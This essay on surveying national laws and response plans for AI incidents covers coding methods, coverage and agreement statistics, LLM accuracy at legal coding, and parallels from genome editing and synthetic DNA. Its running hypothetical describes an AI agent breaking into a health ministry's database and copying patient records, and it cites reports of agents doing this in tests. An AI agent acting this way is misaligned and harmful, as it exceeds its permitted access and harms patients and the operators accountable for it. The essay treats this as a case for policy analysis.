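# Surveys of National Laws and Response Plans as a Measure of Readiness for AI Incidents

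## What legal coverage and readiness for AI incidents mean

A survey of national laws and response plans compares how far countries have prepared for a hazard. Its compilers answer the same questions for each country, such as whether the law obliges anyone to report an outbreak or which ministry takes charge, and present the results as tables, maps or scores. Governments, researchers and international bodies have surveyed preparations for epidemics, weapons control, biotechnology and cyberattacks in this way, and recently for artificial intelligence (AI). How well a good score predicts that a country would cope depends a great deal on what the survey recorded.

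### A hypothetical case

Suppose a travel insurer in country A uses an AI agent, an AI system that can plan and carry out a multi-step task with little human involvement, to collect hospital prices abroad. The insurer built the agent on a model rented from a developer in country C. On a Friday night, the agent finds a flaw in the login page of a health ministry's database in country B, uses it to get in and copies several thousand patient records to the insurer's server. An engineer notices on Sunday. The example is invented, but agents have acted against real systems without permission. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts, published by a British government institute and two AI developers in July 2026, of agents doing this during capability tests.

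It is unclear who has to report the incident and who has to be told. The ministry in B has the most obvious claim to be told, but B's data-protection authority, the regulators in A and the patients have one too. Among those who might have to report, the insurer ran the agent and holds the logs, the developer in C may see odd activity on its model without knowing whose database was involved, and the ministry may have noticed nothing. The deadline also matters, because a duty to report within 24 hours makes someone act on Sunday, which a duty to report "promptly" may not do.

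Stopping the agent is even harder. Officials in B can take the database offline, but they usually cannot give orders to a company in A. Officials in A could, if a law gave them the power and someone alerted them. The developer could probably cut off the insurer's access to the model within minutes, but quite possibly no law in any of the three countries requires anyone to contact the developer.

A survey might record any of four things about country B: that a rule on AI incidents exists, that it binds, that an institution can carry it out, or that the response works in an emergency. Each is only weak evidence for the next. B's rule may be a line in its national AI strategy asking companies to report AI incidents to the technology ministry. A strategy is soft law, meaning guidance that nobody can enforce, while a statute with a deadline and a fine is hard law, which binds. Even with a statute,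 the ministry needs staff, a contact point, and people who can read an agent's logs. It could have all of these and still fail on a Sunday because the duty officer lacks the authority to act or has never rehearsed the call to country A.

The line between guidance and binding law is not always clear. Schwab and colleagues report a Japanese expert's remark that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A survey that sorts documents by legal form will still classify such guidance as soft law.

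How far laws can differ from practice is easier to see in a field with longer records. The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2026* (2026), which benchmarks women's economic rights in 190 economies, scores laws, the policies and institutions that make them effective, and enforcement separately. The global averages were 67 out of 100 for laws, 47 for policies and institutions, and 53 for enforcement. The enforcement score is based on legal experts' opinions rather than a count of cases, so the differences between the scores should be treated with caution. Still, a reader who saw only the 67 would think conditions were better than the Bank does. None of the three scores covers emergencies, when there is no time to appeal or try again.

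### Coverage and readiness

Coverage is the share of countries, people or activity that a rule or arrangement for a given hazard reaches. The figure can change greatly depending on which of these is counted. If sixteen out of twenty countries require developers based there to report AI incidents, coverage by country is 80 percent. But coverage of model development may be close to zero if the other four include the United States and China, where, as Schwab and colleagues note, companies build most of the most capable models.

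Readiness is a country's ability to detect an incident, decide what to do and act in time. This usage comes from disaster management. *Preparedness* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines readiness as the ability "to quickly and appropriately respond when required". It lists legal and budgetary capacity as supports for preparedness, alongside contingency plans, stockpiles and field exercises.

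*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses the word differently. It defines "governance readiness" as a country's preparedness for AI risks, judged by its publicly verifiable arrangements. This is a sensible measure because researchers can get hold of public documents, but a country can publish an arrangement that it has no means of operating.

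The same assessment suggests that legal coverage is more common than readiness. More than half of the 24 countries had relatively stable laws, policies and ethical rules for AI, but only seven did as well on the indicator that combines organisation, resources, willingness to govern and capacity to implement.

The United Kingdom is close to the reverse case. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. But Schwab and colleagues found that the institute has no statutory mandate or enforcement powers, and that it tests the models companies choose to submit. A coder who looked only for binding duties would miss one of the more capable public teams in the field. Still, the institute provides only partial readiness, because it may well be able to work out what the insurer's agent did but could not order anyone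 to switch the agent off.

A country can also have AI laws that don't cover a particular incident. South Korea is one of the few countries with binding obligations for developers of powerful AI models, but as of July 2026 its AI legislation created no channel for reporting incidents. The only reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found there is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so if the database in the hypothetical case were Korean, neither the AI law nor those guidelines would specify whom the insurer should call.

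### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has supplied the vocabulary that much of this work borrows. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

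- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

"Use" includes misuse, deliberate or not. A serious AI incident is an AI incident that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious instance of one of the other harms. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, therefore counts as a hazard.

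Copying several thousand patient records would breach data-protection law in many countries, which makes the insurer's case an incident under the rights heading. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide whether such an incident is serious, and jurisdictions differ. Under the European Union's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights is enough for a "serious incident", even if the infringement itself is not serious. The same theft could therefore be a serious incident under EU law but only an ordinary one under the OECD's wording.

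If the login page had kept the agent out, the event would have been a near miss. If the agent had got in and looked around but copied nothing, people could disagree about whether it was a near miss or an incident.

These boundaries determine what a survey finds. Schwab and colleagues counted only reporting duties that arise once serious harm has happened. They acknowledge that a country that requires companies to report only near misses would look the same in their data as a country with no reporting duty. Counting hazards would not measure near misses either, because Perset and Aranda also count as hazards features of a system's design, training and operating context that have not yet produced any event.

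### Models, providers and deployers

General-purpose AI means AI models that can perform many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots, as opposed to a system that only reads X-rays. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the agents and systems built on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". The World Internet Conference uses a broader definition that includes models at the frontier of a specialised domain. It declines to define the frontier by model size or computing power, rightly noting that the frontier moves. This complicates surveys of laws, because a statute has to set a boundary and that boundary will become outdated.

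The European definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If the agent had been running on an unreleased model inside the developer's laboratory, lawyers would have to settle whether the rules for general-purpose models applied.

Duties fall on people and companies, usually distinguished as providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. In the hypothetical case, the developer in C provides the model and the insurer deploys the agent. But the insurer also assembled the agent, and under the European definitions a company that builds a system on someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name can also be a provider. A reporting duty on "the provider" might therefore apply to either company or both.

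### Why a new hazard is hard to survey

A novel hazard here means one that few laws mention and few countries have yet had to deal with, such as frontier AI.

The most obvious problem is the lack of defined terms. A researcher who studies smallpox laws can search for "smallpox", but Schwab and colleagues had to search for general-purpose AI and related terms. Of the twenty binding instruments they judged relevant, fifteen never define the thing they regulate. Readers must therefore judge whether such a law applies to a given model, and careful readers may disagree.

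Older laws may also cover the hazard unintentionally. Country B very likely has a statute against breaking into computers and perhaps a duty to report leaks of personal data, and neither needs to mention AI to apply to the insurer. Governments also use such laws on purpose, sending AI incidents through reporting systems built for cyberattacks or bank failures. Schwab and colleagues point out that these systems keep their original criteria for what must be reported. An AI incident that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however grave it is. A survey will therefore understate coverage if it counts only AI laws and overstate it if it counts every law that might apply. I know of no rule of thumb that avoids both errors, so someone has to test each older law against particular kinds of incident.

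The third difficulty is that there is little experience with AI incidents to learn from. Epidemiologists can study centuries of outbreaks to learn which preparations made a difference. Schwab and colleagues cite figures from the AI Incident Database, a public record, which logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but researchers can't tell from a list of harms which national rules helped. Survey designers therefore have to guess which questions matter, usually by borrowing from work on older hazards.

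### Three kinds of survey

Researchers can code legal texts, which means reading them against fixed questions and recording the answers as data. Schwab and colleagues did this using only official texts, not summaries. Anyone can check the results against the laws themselves. The data show what legal instruments require, "not what happens in practice". They also show the powers a regulator has on paper, regardless of its staff or budget.

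Governments can also assess themselves by questionnaire. The largest example comes from the International Health Regulations, an agreement among 196 states on detecting and reporting health emergencies. Each year, the World Health Organization (WHO) asks these states to grade themselves from 1 to 5 on 35 indicators across 15 capacities, from laboratories to financing. Grades are converted to percentages, with a 3 becoming 60 percent, and the score for a capacity is the average of its indicators. A country that gives itself the lowest grade throughout therefore still scores 20 percent. Officials know things about their own ministries that outsiders can't learn from statutes, but they have reasons to look good, and WHO cautions that states interpret the questions differently.

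Kandel, Chungonga and Mahjour (2019), in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, compared governments' self-assessments with evaluations that included outside experts. In 2017 governments averaged 75 percent on the self-assessment questionnaire and 56 percent in the external evaluations. After WHO introduced a simpler questionnaire in 2018, the averages were 53.2 and 52.6 percent, and the correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.59 to 0.87. This improvement is encouraging, but self-assessed scores fell by about 22 points in a year, presumably because the questions had changed rather than because health systems had got worse. Even when the two measures agree, both can fail to show how a country would perform in an epidemic.

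Experts can rate countries from outside, as the World Internet Conference's contributors did on 22 indicators. They can consider things that a coder must ignore, such as whether an agency does its job well, but their ratings depend heavily on who they are and what they can see. Some surveys combine methods. For Business Ready, a benchmark of business regulation, the World Bank's *General Methodology* has specialists answer questionnaires on rules and public services, and firms report how efficiently things run for them.

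In the insurer's case, a coder would find country B's reporting clause, the ministry would say on a questionnaire that it has a contact point, and an expert might judge whether the contact point is competent. WHO's monitoring framework also includes simulation exercises and reviews after real events, both of which come closer to the emergency itself. A modest exercise for country B would be to call the contact point on a Sunday and ask whoever answers to reach the regulator in country A.

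## How national laws are turned into comparable data

Most methods for coding laws come from American public health. Burris, Hitchcock and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Surveillance*, trace them to two groups. Lawyers surveyed state laws to show officials what the rules were. Researchers who evaluated large policy changes, such as a higher drinking age, needed numbers showing which states had which rules and when, so that they could compare them with deaths or injuries. Burris and colleagues call the combined practice policy surveillance, meaning the ongoing, systematic and scientific collection and analysis of laws that matter for public health. Temple University, where Burris teaches, notes in its training module *What is Policy Surveillance?* (2022) that the technique works for any type of law.

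Legal epidemiology, the study of how laws affect health, depends on such data, and the data are often poor. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing in Legal Epidemiology Studies* (Weber-Fares, Cochlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 177 published studies, of which 8 percent gave no source for their legal data and 40 percent relied entirely on secondary websites, which may not reproduce the law exactly. The paper also describes a study of opioid deaths in which critics found the wrong start dates for the laws being evaluated. The steps below are largely meant to prevent such mistakes.

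### From question to codebook

A coder can answer "Does a law in force on 1 December 2026 require a company to report an AI incident to a public authority?" by pointing to a legal text. Follow-up questions can record who must report, how quickly and with what penalty. "Is this country prepared for AI incidents?" is a poor coding question because no coder could answer it from a statute.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, includes only features that people can assess "without excessive discretion". This makes the results easier to reproduce but favours features that are easy to find in a text, such as a 24-hour deadline.

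Detailed questions are usually worth the extra work. Burris and colleagues describe how the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county coded the tobacco policies of 19 school districts. All 19 met the minimum requirements of state law, so a yes/no column for "has a tobacco policy" would have shown full coverage. But almost 30 percent of the districts had not explicitly banned electronic smoking devices, which were new and increasingly popular with teenagers. A survey of AI incident rules that counts older laws could similarly show coverage while missing gaps in how those laws address AI.

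The team then chooses its countries and a cut-off date. *Foodborne illness outbreaks linked to unpasteurised milk* codes the laws in effect in the fifty US states and the District of Columbia on 8 May 2019, the day they were downloaded. It covers only milk sold for people to drink, which leaves out cheese and pet food. Stating these limits lets readers judge them. The date matters even more for AI, where laws change quickly. One of the five instruments in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* is President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, and another is a Brazilian bill. A survey of law in force on 1 February 2025 would exclude both.

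A dataset covering a single date can show which countries had a rule then. To learn whether the rule helped, researchers generally need a longitudinal dataset, which records each version of the law and when it took effect. Longitudinal datasets take much more work to build, so a team should decide early whether it needs one.

Researchers next search for the statutes and regulations themselves, and record their search terms and sources. Temple University's *Quality Control Research* (2022) recommends that two people search the same jurisdictions independently. If they find 100 relevant laws between them and 96 appear on both lists, the rate of divergence is 4 percent. Once the rate drops below 5 percent, a second person needs to search only a fifth of the remaining jurisdictions.

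A divergence of 4 percent between two searchers does not count the laws that both missed. Suppose they find 100 laws between them, and each misses two that the other found. Each then found 96 of the other's 98, or about 98 percent. That is a fair estimate of the share of all relevant laws each searcher finds only if their mistakes are independent, and two people with the same list of search terms will tend to miss the same laws. If both search for "artificial intelligence", neither will find an incident-reporting rule that refers to "automated decision tools".

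The codebook is the written set of questions, permitted answers and rules for difficult cases. For AI incidents, it would have to specify, for example, whether "shall endeavour to report" counts as binding and whether to include a law that has passed but not yet taken effect. Teams can't foresee all of these problems. For *Intersection of policy and Immunization Information Systems (IIS)*, a study of US laws on vaccination registries, researchers drafted questions, tried them on a batch of laws and revised them after examining how well they worked.

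Even a finished codebook may be incomplete. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses a published political science codebook for identifying when politicians claim credit. Independent coders who applied it reached an agreement score of only about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Coders on an original team often learn how to treat hard cases through training and discussion, and they don't write down everything they learn.

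### Coding, checking and updating

Temple University's *Quality Control Coding* (2022) sets out a procedure for catching disagreements between coders. Two people code the same records without seeing each other's answers, and a supervisor divides the number of differing answers by the total. In a survey that asks twenty questions about each of ten countries, 16 differing answers out of 200 would be a divergence of 8 percent. Both coders would keep coding every record until the rate fell below 5 percent, after which only a fifth of the records would need to be coded twice.

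How the team resolves a disagreement between coders depends on its cause. A coder who misread a deadline can correct the answer. If careful coders disagree because the question or the law is vague, the team has to reword the question, collect more law or add a possible answer, and then recode the countries it has already finished. Near the end, someone new to the project codes a random 20 percent of the records using only the written protocol and background research. This is a good test of whether the protocol includes the team's conventions.

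International surveys also need people who know the local language and legal system. *Global Legal Environment for LGBTQ+ Sexuality and Public Health* used two coders, with native speakers as the primary coders for most texts. A local lawyer may know that a court has suspended a statute, or that the deadline missing from an act is in a ministerial order. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* drew on interviews with experts, some of whom had helped to draft or implement the rules. Those people know the rules very well but may overstate how much the rules achieve.

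Finally, the team publishes the data, ideally with a link from every answer to the passage that supports it, and keeps the data up to date. Updating seems to be the step teams skip most often. A 2014 scan cited by Burris and colleagues found only six regularly updated American portals that offered health-policy data for download. It also found more than 150 other websites with fifty-state information, most of them one-off efforts.

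### Laws, provisions or countries

The same legal texts can give different totals depending on the unit counted. Suppose one country has a single AI act with ten reporting clauses and another has three short acts with one reporting clause each. The second country leads if the survey counts laws, the first leads if it counts provisions, and they tie if it records only whether each country has a reporting rule. Provisions are the best unit for studying what the law demands and of whom, but wordy drafting can make a country look more demanding than it is.

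*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 684 US federal documents on AI to measure breadth, the share that mention a given sector or risk, and depth, the share of those that treat it in detail. Although a panel of 272 experts had rated finance and health care as highly vulnerable to AI risks, these sectors received less attention than public administration or national security. The collection includes proposed as well as enacted laws, and it mostly leaves out general laws that happen to apply to AI. As Hung and colleagues acknowledge, the results therefore do not show that banks or hospitals lack oversight.

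The European Union (EU) complicates any count by country because an EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, without each parliament passing its own version. A hypothetical survey might cover those 27 countries, which share an EU reporting rule, and 30 others, six of which have their own. The share of jurisdictions with a rule is 23 percent (7 of 31) if the EU counts once and 58 percent (33 of 57) if each member state counts separately.

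Either figure can be right, depending on the question. To judge how far an idea has spread, the 23 percent is the one to use, because it is the share of separate lawmaking bodies that have acted. The 58 percent is the share of countries in which a company faces the duty. Treating the 27 member states as 27 independent decisions would badly overstate the evidence. Researchers can also easily count the same regulation twice by listing both the EU and Germany.

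The best choice also depends on what a survey records about each place. The text of an EU regulation is the same in every member state, so it needs only one row, and Schwab and colleagues counted the EU as one of their twenty places. But member states appoint their own supervisory authorities, which may differ greatly in staff and skill, so a survey of emergency contact points needs 27 rows. A similar choice arises within countries. The vaccination-registry study has 53 jurisdictions because it counts New York City and Philadelphia as well as the fifty states and the District of Columbia.

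### Two formulas for coverage

Simple coverage treats all countries equally:

simple coverage = countries with the rule ÷ countries surveyed

Weighted coverage gives each country a weight, such as its population or its share of some activity:

weighted coverage = total weight of countries with the rule ÷ total weight of all countries surveyed

The weighted version is Σwᵢxᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if country i has the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the country's weight. If every weight is 1, this equals simple coverage. The invented figures below show how much the two measures can differ.

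| Country | Reporting rule? | Population (millions) | Share of frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | 10 | 0% |
| Q | Yes | 30 | 5% |
| R | No | 20 | 0% |
| S | No | 40 | 80% |
| T | Yes | 300 | 15% |
| Coverage | 60% | 85% | 20% |

Three of the five countries, or 60 percent, have the rule. They have 340 million of the five countries' 400 million people, or 85 percent, but only 20 percent of frontier development. Population is a reasonable weight for a rule that protects patients in the country where they live. The share of development is more informative for a duty on developers, though it is harder to measure.

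Weighting by population also solves much of the EU problem, because the EU's population is the same whether it is entered as one row or 27. Weighting does not help when a law applies outside the country that passed it. If country T's rule also applied to any developer selling there, it would cover some of the development in S, and the 20 percent figure would be too low.

Weighting can reveal gaps that don't show up in a simple count. In the Seattle area, the number of cities with tobacco-free parks rose from five in 2010 to fourteen in 2013. But Burris and colleagues report that such policies were less common in cities where more people smoked. Coverage would have been lower if each city had been weighted by its number of smokers.

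### How much two coders agree

Suppose two coders read 100 provisions, each marks 20 as binding, and they give the same answer on 90. Ninety percent agreement sounds excellent, but most of the provisions are non-binding, so the coders would often have agreed even by guessing. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

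If each coder had labelled 20 percent of the provisions as binding at random, they would have agreed on "binding" for 4 percent of provisions (0.2 × 0.2) and on "non-binding" for 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which means the coders achieved a little over two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

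For these numbers to work, both coders must have marked the same 15 provisions as binding, and each must have marked five that the other did not. A survey that reports the number of binding provisions could therefore give any figure from 15 to 25, depending on how the team settles the ten provisions on which the coders disagreed.

Kappa can also understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, reports that two coders gave the same answer for 91 percent of incidents on a preliminary screen. In most of those incidents, nobody had stopped the system. If each coder had put 90 percent of incidents in that category, chance agreement would have been 0.82 and kappa only 0.5. The article sensibly recommends reading kappa together with the raw rate. Raw agreement was lower on how the system was stopped (80 percent) and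 on feasibility (60 percent), probably because these questions required more judgment.

High agreement between coders doesn't make an answer correct, since two people can misread a law in the same way. *The Law of Stop* also checked a sample of the cases on which its coders agreed, and corrected some of them.

### What "nothing found" is worth

A blank in a table of laws can mean that researchers searched and found no rule, that they could not obtain the laws, or that they never looked. Only the first confirms that no rule exists. *Laws for health and care worker protection and rights* reports data for 182 of the WHO's 194 member states and leaves the other twelve blank, because its researchers could obtain neither the laws nor official reports on them. Entering those twelve as "no" would have made the world's laws look worse than the evidence justified. *Childhood obesity governance in Qatar*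 is stricter, and draws conclusions only about the documents that its researchers retrieved and scored.

Even a confirmed absence can be wrong, because searches miss things. How often depends on how common the rule is and how good the search is. Let p be the share of countries that have the rule, and d the share of existing rules that the search finds. If coders never mistake something else for a rule, then:

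probability that a blank is a real absence = (1 − p) ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − d)]

If 20 of 50 countries have a reporting rule, a search that finds 90 percent of existing rules will find 18 and record no rule for the other 32 countries. Of those 32, 30 (about 94 percent) really have no rule. A search that finds only 60 percent will find 12 and record no rule for 38 countries, of which 30 (about 79 percent) really have none. The second search misses the rules of eight countries, so reported coverage is 24 percent instead of the true 40 percent.

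A blank is more likely to be correct when few countries have a rule, as tends to be the case for a new hazard. If only 10 percent of countries have one, a blank from the weaker search is correct about 96 percent of the time. But that search still misses four in ten existing rules, which is a serious problem for anyone studying the few countries that have them.

Researchers seldom know d, the share of existing rules that their search finds, but they can estimate it. One way is to ask local lawyers to list the rules they already know and check how many of them the search found. A survey that reported this estimate wherever it found no rule would be far more useful than one that reported only "no".

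### How accurately language models code laws

Large language models could make this work much cheaper. The best tests of their accuracy use the US Department of Labor's survey of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes about half a dozen lawyers roughly six months to produce. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the survey into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions and answers. They gave five models passages that a search program had retrieved from state codes, and the best model was right 68 percent of the time. The models were mostly small ones from 2024, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

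*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes/no questions from the same source. Two were commercial products from Westlaw and LexisNexis. The third, STARA, is a research tool that splits up legal codes while preserving their structure, attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each provision, and then has a language model classify it. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of existing provisions that the tool finds.

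| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The commercial tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw AI found most provisions but also reported many that did not exist. For example, it misread laws about deducting child support from unemployment benefits as authorizing the recovery of food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI missed 71 percent of the provisions. If 40 percent of states had a given rule, a tool with that miss rate would be right only about 68 percent of the time when it reported that a state lacked the rule, even if it had no false positives. Assuming that no state had the rule would be right 60 percent of the time. Half of Lexis+ AI's answers to 24 test questions also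 changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

The last row of the table comes from Afane and colleagues, who checked 181 cases in which STARA appeared to have reported a provision that did not exist. In 135 of them, the provision was real and the government lawyers had missed it. The published error counts suggest that the lawyers had found somewhat more than four in five of the provisions now known to exist. This is a useful benchmark for d because the lawyers are a skilled team that repeats the same survey regularly. A first survey of AI incident rules in dozens of languages would probably find a smaller share.

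The 92 percent figure calls for some caution. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, and they checked its apparent errors much more thoroughly than those of its competitors. The competitors' true scores are therefore probably a little higher than the table shows. Of the other 46 false positives, 44 were reasoning errors, many involving expired rules. For instance, Michigan's code still contains a formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and the question did not specify whether such rules counted.

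STARA also missed 69 provisions. More than a third of these came from two questions, mainly because a keyword filter had removed laws with unusual wording before the model could read them. Some states' rules were in regulations or administrative guidance, which STARA did not search in this test. Both problems would be worse for AI incidents, because the terms are less settled and much of the relevant material is outside statutes.

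Unwritten conventions can cause coding errors by models as well as people. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) tested now-outdated versions of ChatGPT by having them sort summaries of legal cases by policy area. With simple prompts, they matched the human coders 50 to 55 percent of the time. The human coders had usually filed employment disputes in the entertainment industry under "Culture", while the model tended to choose "Labor". Many readers would also choose "Labor", so part of the measured error comes from a gap in the instructions.

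Weber-Fares and colleagues report that researchers at Temple are testing an AI assistant as a second coder, and that small changes to the prompt noticeably improved its accuracy. In some jurisdictions it matched human coders more than 90 percent of the time. But legal epidemiology still has no benchmark of its own, so each team has to test its own model on its own questions. Hung and colleagues took their classifications from a project that had compared several models with human experts on six documents before running the best one on more than a thousand. Six documents are enough to expose an obviously bad model but too few to provide reliable error rates for 24 kinds of risk.

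Agreement among several models is only limited evidence that their coding is correct. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.858 among three models from different companies that classified passages in privacy policies. It cautions that this mostly reflects a clear prompt and a manageable task, and is not equivalent to agreement among human experts. Disagreement between models is more informative. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on texts where models agreed, but only 60 percent of the time where they did not. The texts were not specifically legal, but the result suggests that a team could have models code everything, then have lawyers review the provisions the models disagree on and a random sample of the rest. The sample should include many blank entries, because they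 have no citation to check and someone has to repeat the search.

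## What surveys found in biotechnology, weapons control and cybersecurity

Anyone classifying laws on AI incidents has to decide how far older, more general laws apply. Researchers have faced the same problem with genome editing, synthetic DNA, weapons materials and cyberattacks. Genome editing is the easiest to start with because the act is simple to define and most of the laws predate the technology.

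### Heritable genome editing

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place, and CRISPR, a technique from 2012 and 2013, made it much easier. The editing is heritable if someone edits an egg, sperm or embryo and uses it to start a pregnancy, since the child can then pass the change on. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, looked for relevant laws, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries and found some in 96. They asked separately about editing embryos in the laboratory and about starting a pregnancy. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, an account by one of the survey's co-authors, breaks down the answers for the 96 countries:

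| Policy | Laboratory research | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Bans it outright | 19 | 70 |
| Bans it with exceptions | 4 | 5 |
| Permits it | 11 | 0 |
| Indeterminate | 6 | 3 |
| No specific policy | 56 | 18 |

The 75 countries that ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo make up 96 percent of the countries with a policy on the question, 71 percent of the countries surveyed and a little under 40 percent of all countries. The Center for Genetics and Society uses the 96 percent figure to argue against the common belief that heritable editing takes place in a legal vacuum. The argument is sound for countries that have a policy, but the figure leaves out those that don't, which are the ones someone looking for a permissive jurisdiction would choose.

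The main gap is in laboratory research, where 56 countries have no specific policy. Some of these countries may still regulate such research. As the Center for Genetics and Society points out, a country with general rules on embryo research has little reason to pass a law permitting one technique.

Many of the bans on heritable genome editing come from older rules. Canada's 2004 law on assisted reproduction makes it an offence to alter a human cell or embryo so that descendants can inherit the change. It covers CRISPR without mentioning it because it prohibits the result, whatever the method. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on biomedicine, does the same for the 29 countries listed under it in Baylis and colleagues' *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (2020). In fourteen of these, the treaty is the only text coded as a ban. For Albania, Bahrain, Belarus and Croatia, the coded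 ban is an inference from a general prohibition on embryo research. Burundi's ban comes from a chapter on cloning and assisted reproduction that forbids anything that would "denature the human species".

The survey gives no total for bans that rest on older or more general law. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* states that existing written law does not mention gene editing, because legislators drafted it before the technology existed. This is true of most of the statutes, but India's 2017 ethics guidelines name CRISPR, and Japan issued guidelines on editing embryos in 2019.

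The bans also differ in force. Offenders face up to fifteen years in prison in Greece and up to three in Switzerland. Japan relies on research guidelines, and the entry for the Holy See is a doctrinal instruction of the Catholic Church. The United States has no criminal ban, but Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to spend money on considering applications for trials that involve heritable editing, so no such trial can get permission. An earlier survey of 39 countries, *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing into in vitro fertilization*, separated bans in legislation (25 countries) from bans in guidelines (4), whereas the total of 75 counts both kinds together.

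Two of the 75 were not in effect. The country tables mark the Irish and Lebanese bans as drafts, but the published totals add up only if both are included. Leaving them out would give 73, which hardly changes the result. The same choice could completely change the result of a survey of AI laws, because there are many AI bills and few laws.

Cloning laws were the hardest texts to code. Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia have nearly identical provisions that forbid people to "manipulate any genetic material" and then mention cloning. A lawyer could read these as banning all genetic manipulation of embryos or only manipulation for cloning. The tables mark Nigeria's provision as indeterminate and give no answer for the other two. When a critic questioned the survey's readings, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied in *Response to Levrier* that they had categorised the texts as written, without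 examining each country's legal context or guessing how courts might rule. This is a reasonable limit for a survey of 106 countries, but a court's reading matters most in the uncertain cases.

China's experience suggests that a rule can exist but do little. In 2003, the government issued ethical principles that prohibited implanting genetically modified research embryos. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts how, in 2018, the scientist He Jiankui edited the CCR5 gene in embryos to prevent children from inheriting HIV from their father, and babies were born. The principles carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted him under a general law against practising medicine without a qualification. China added a specific offence to its criminal code in 2021. We can't tell from one violation how many other scientists the principles deterred,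 but a survey in 2017 could fairly have recorded China as a country with a ban.

International follow-up has been slow. WHO published a governance framework for human genome editing in 2021 and recommended reviewing its implementation after three years. According to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, no review had appeared by the end of 2025. Patients can also travel abroad for procedures that their own country bans. In late 2026, the news outlet STAT reported that clinics in countries without regulation routinely offer "three-person IVF", a related fertility technique that the United States prohibits.

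### Synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. Most orders are harmless, but scientists have used synthetic DNA to recreate the polio virus and the 1918 influenza virus. Many suppliers therefore screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and, if they find a match, checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) reviews the laws on screening and describes two tests of how well it works. In 2006, a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA to a private address. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how easily a buyer could get fragments of the 1918 virus.

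As of April 2026, no country had a law requiring all suppliers to screen. But the number of countries with "coverage" depends heavily on which rules count:

| What counts as coverage | Countries |
|---|---|
| A law requiring all suppliers to screen orders | 0 |
| A rule that publicly funded researchers must buy from suppliers that screen | 1 (United States) |
| Official screening guidance, backed by laws that cover some synthetic DNA | 2 (United States and United Kingdom) |
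| Laws on dangerous pathogens that cover some synthetic DNA | at least 4, probably 5 (adding Canada, France and apparently China) |
| Export licences for listed genetic material, including synthetic DNA | at least 43 |
| A treaty duty to prevent the development of biological weapons | 188 |

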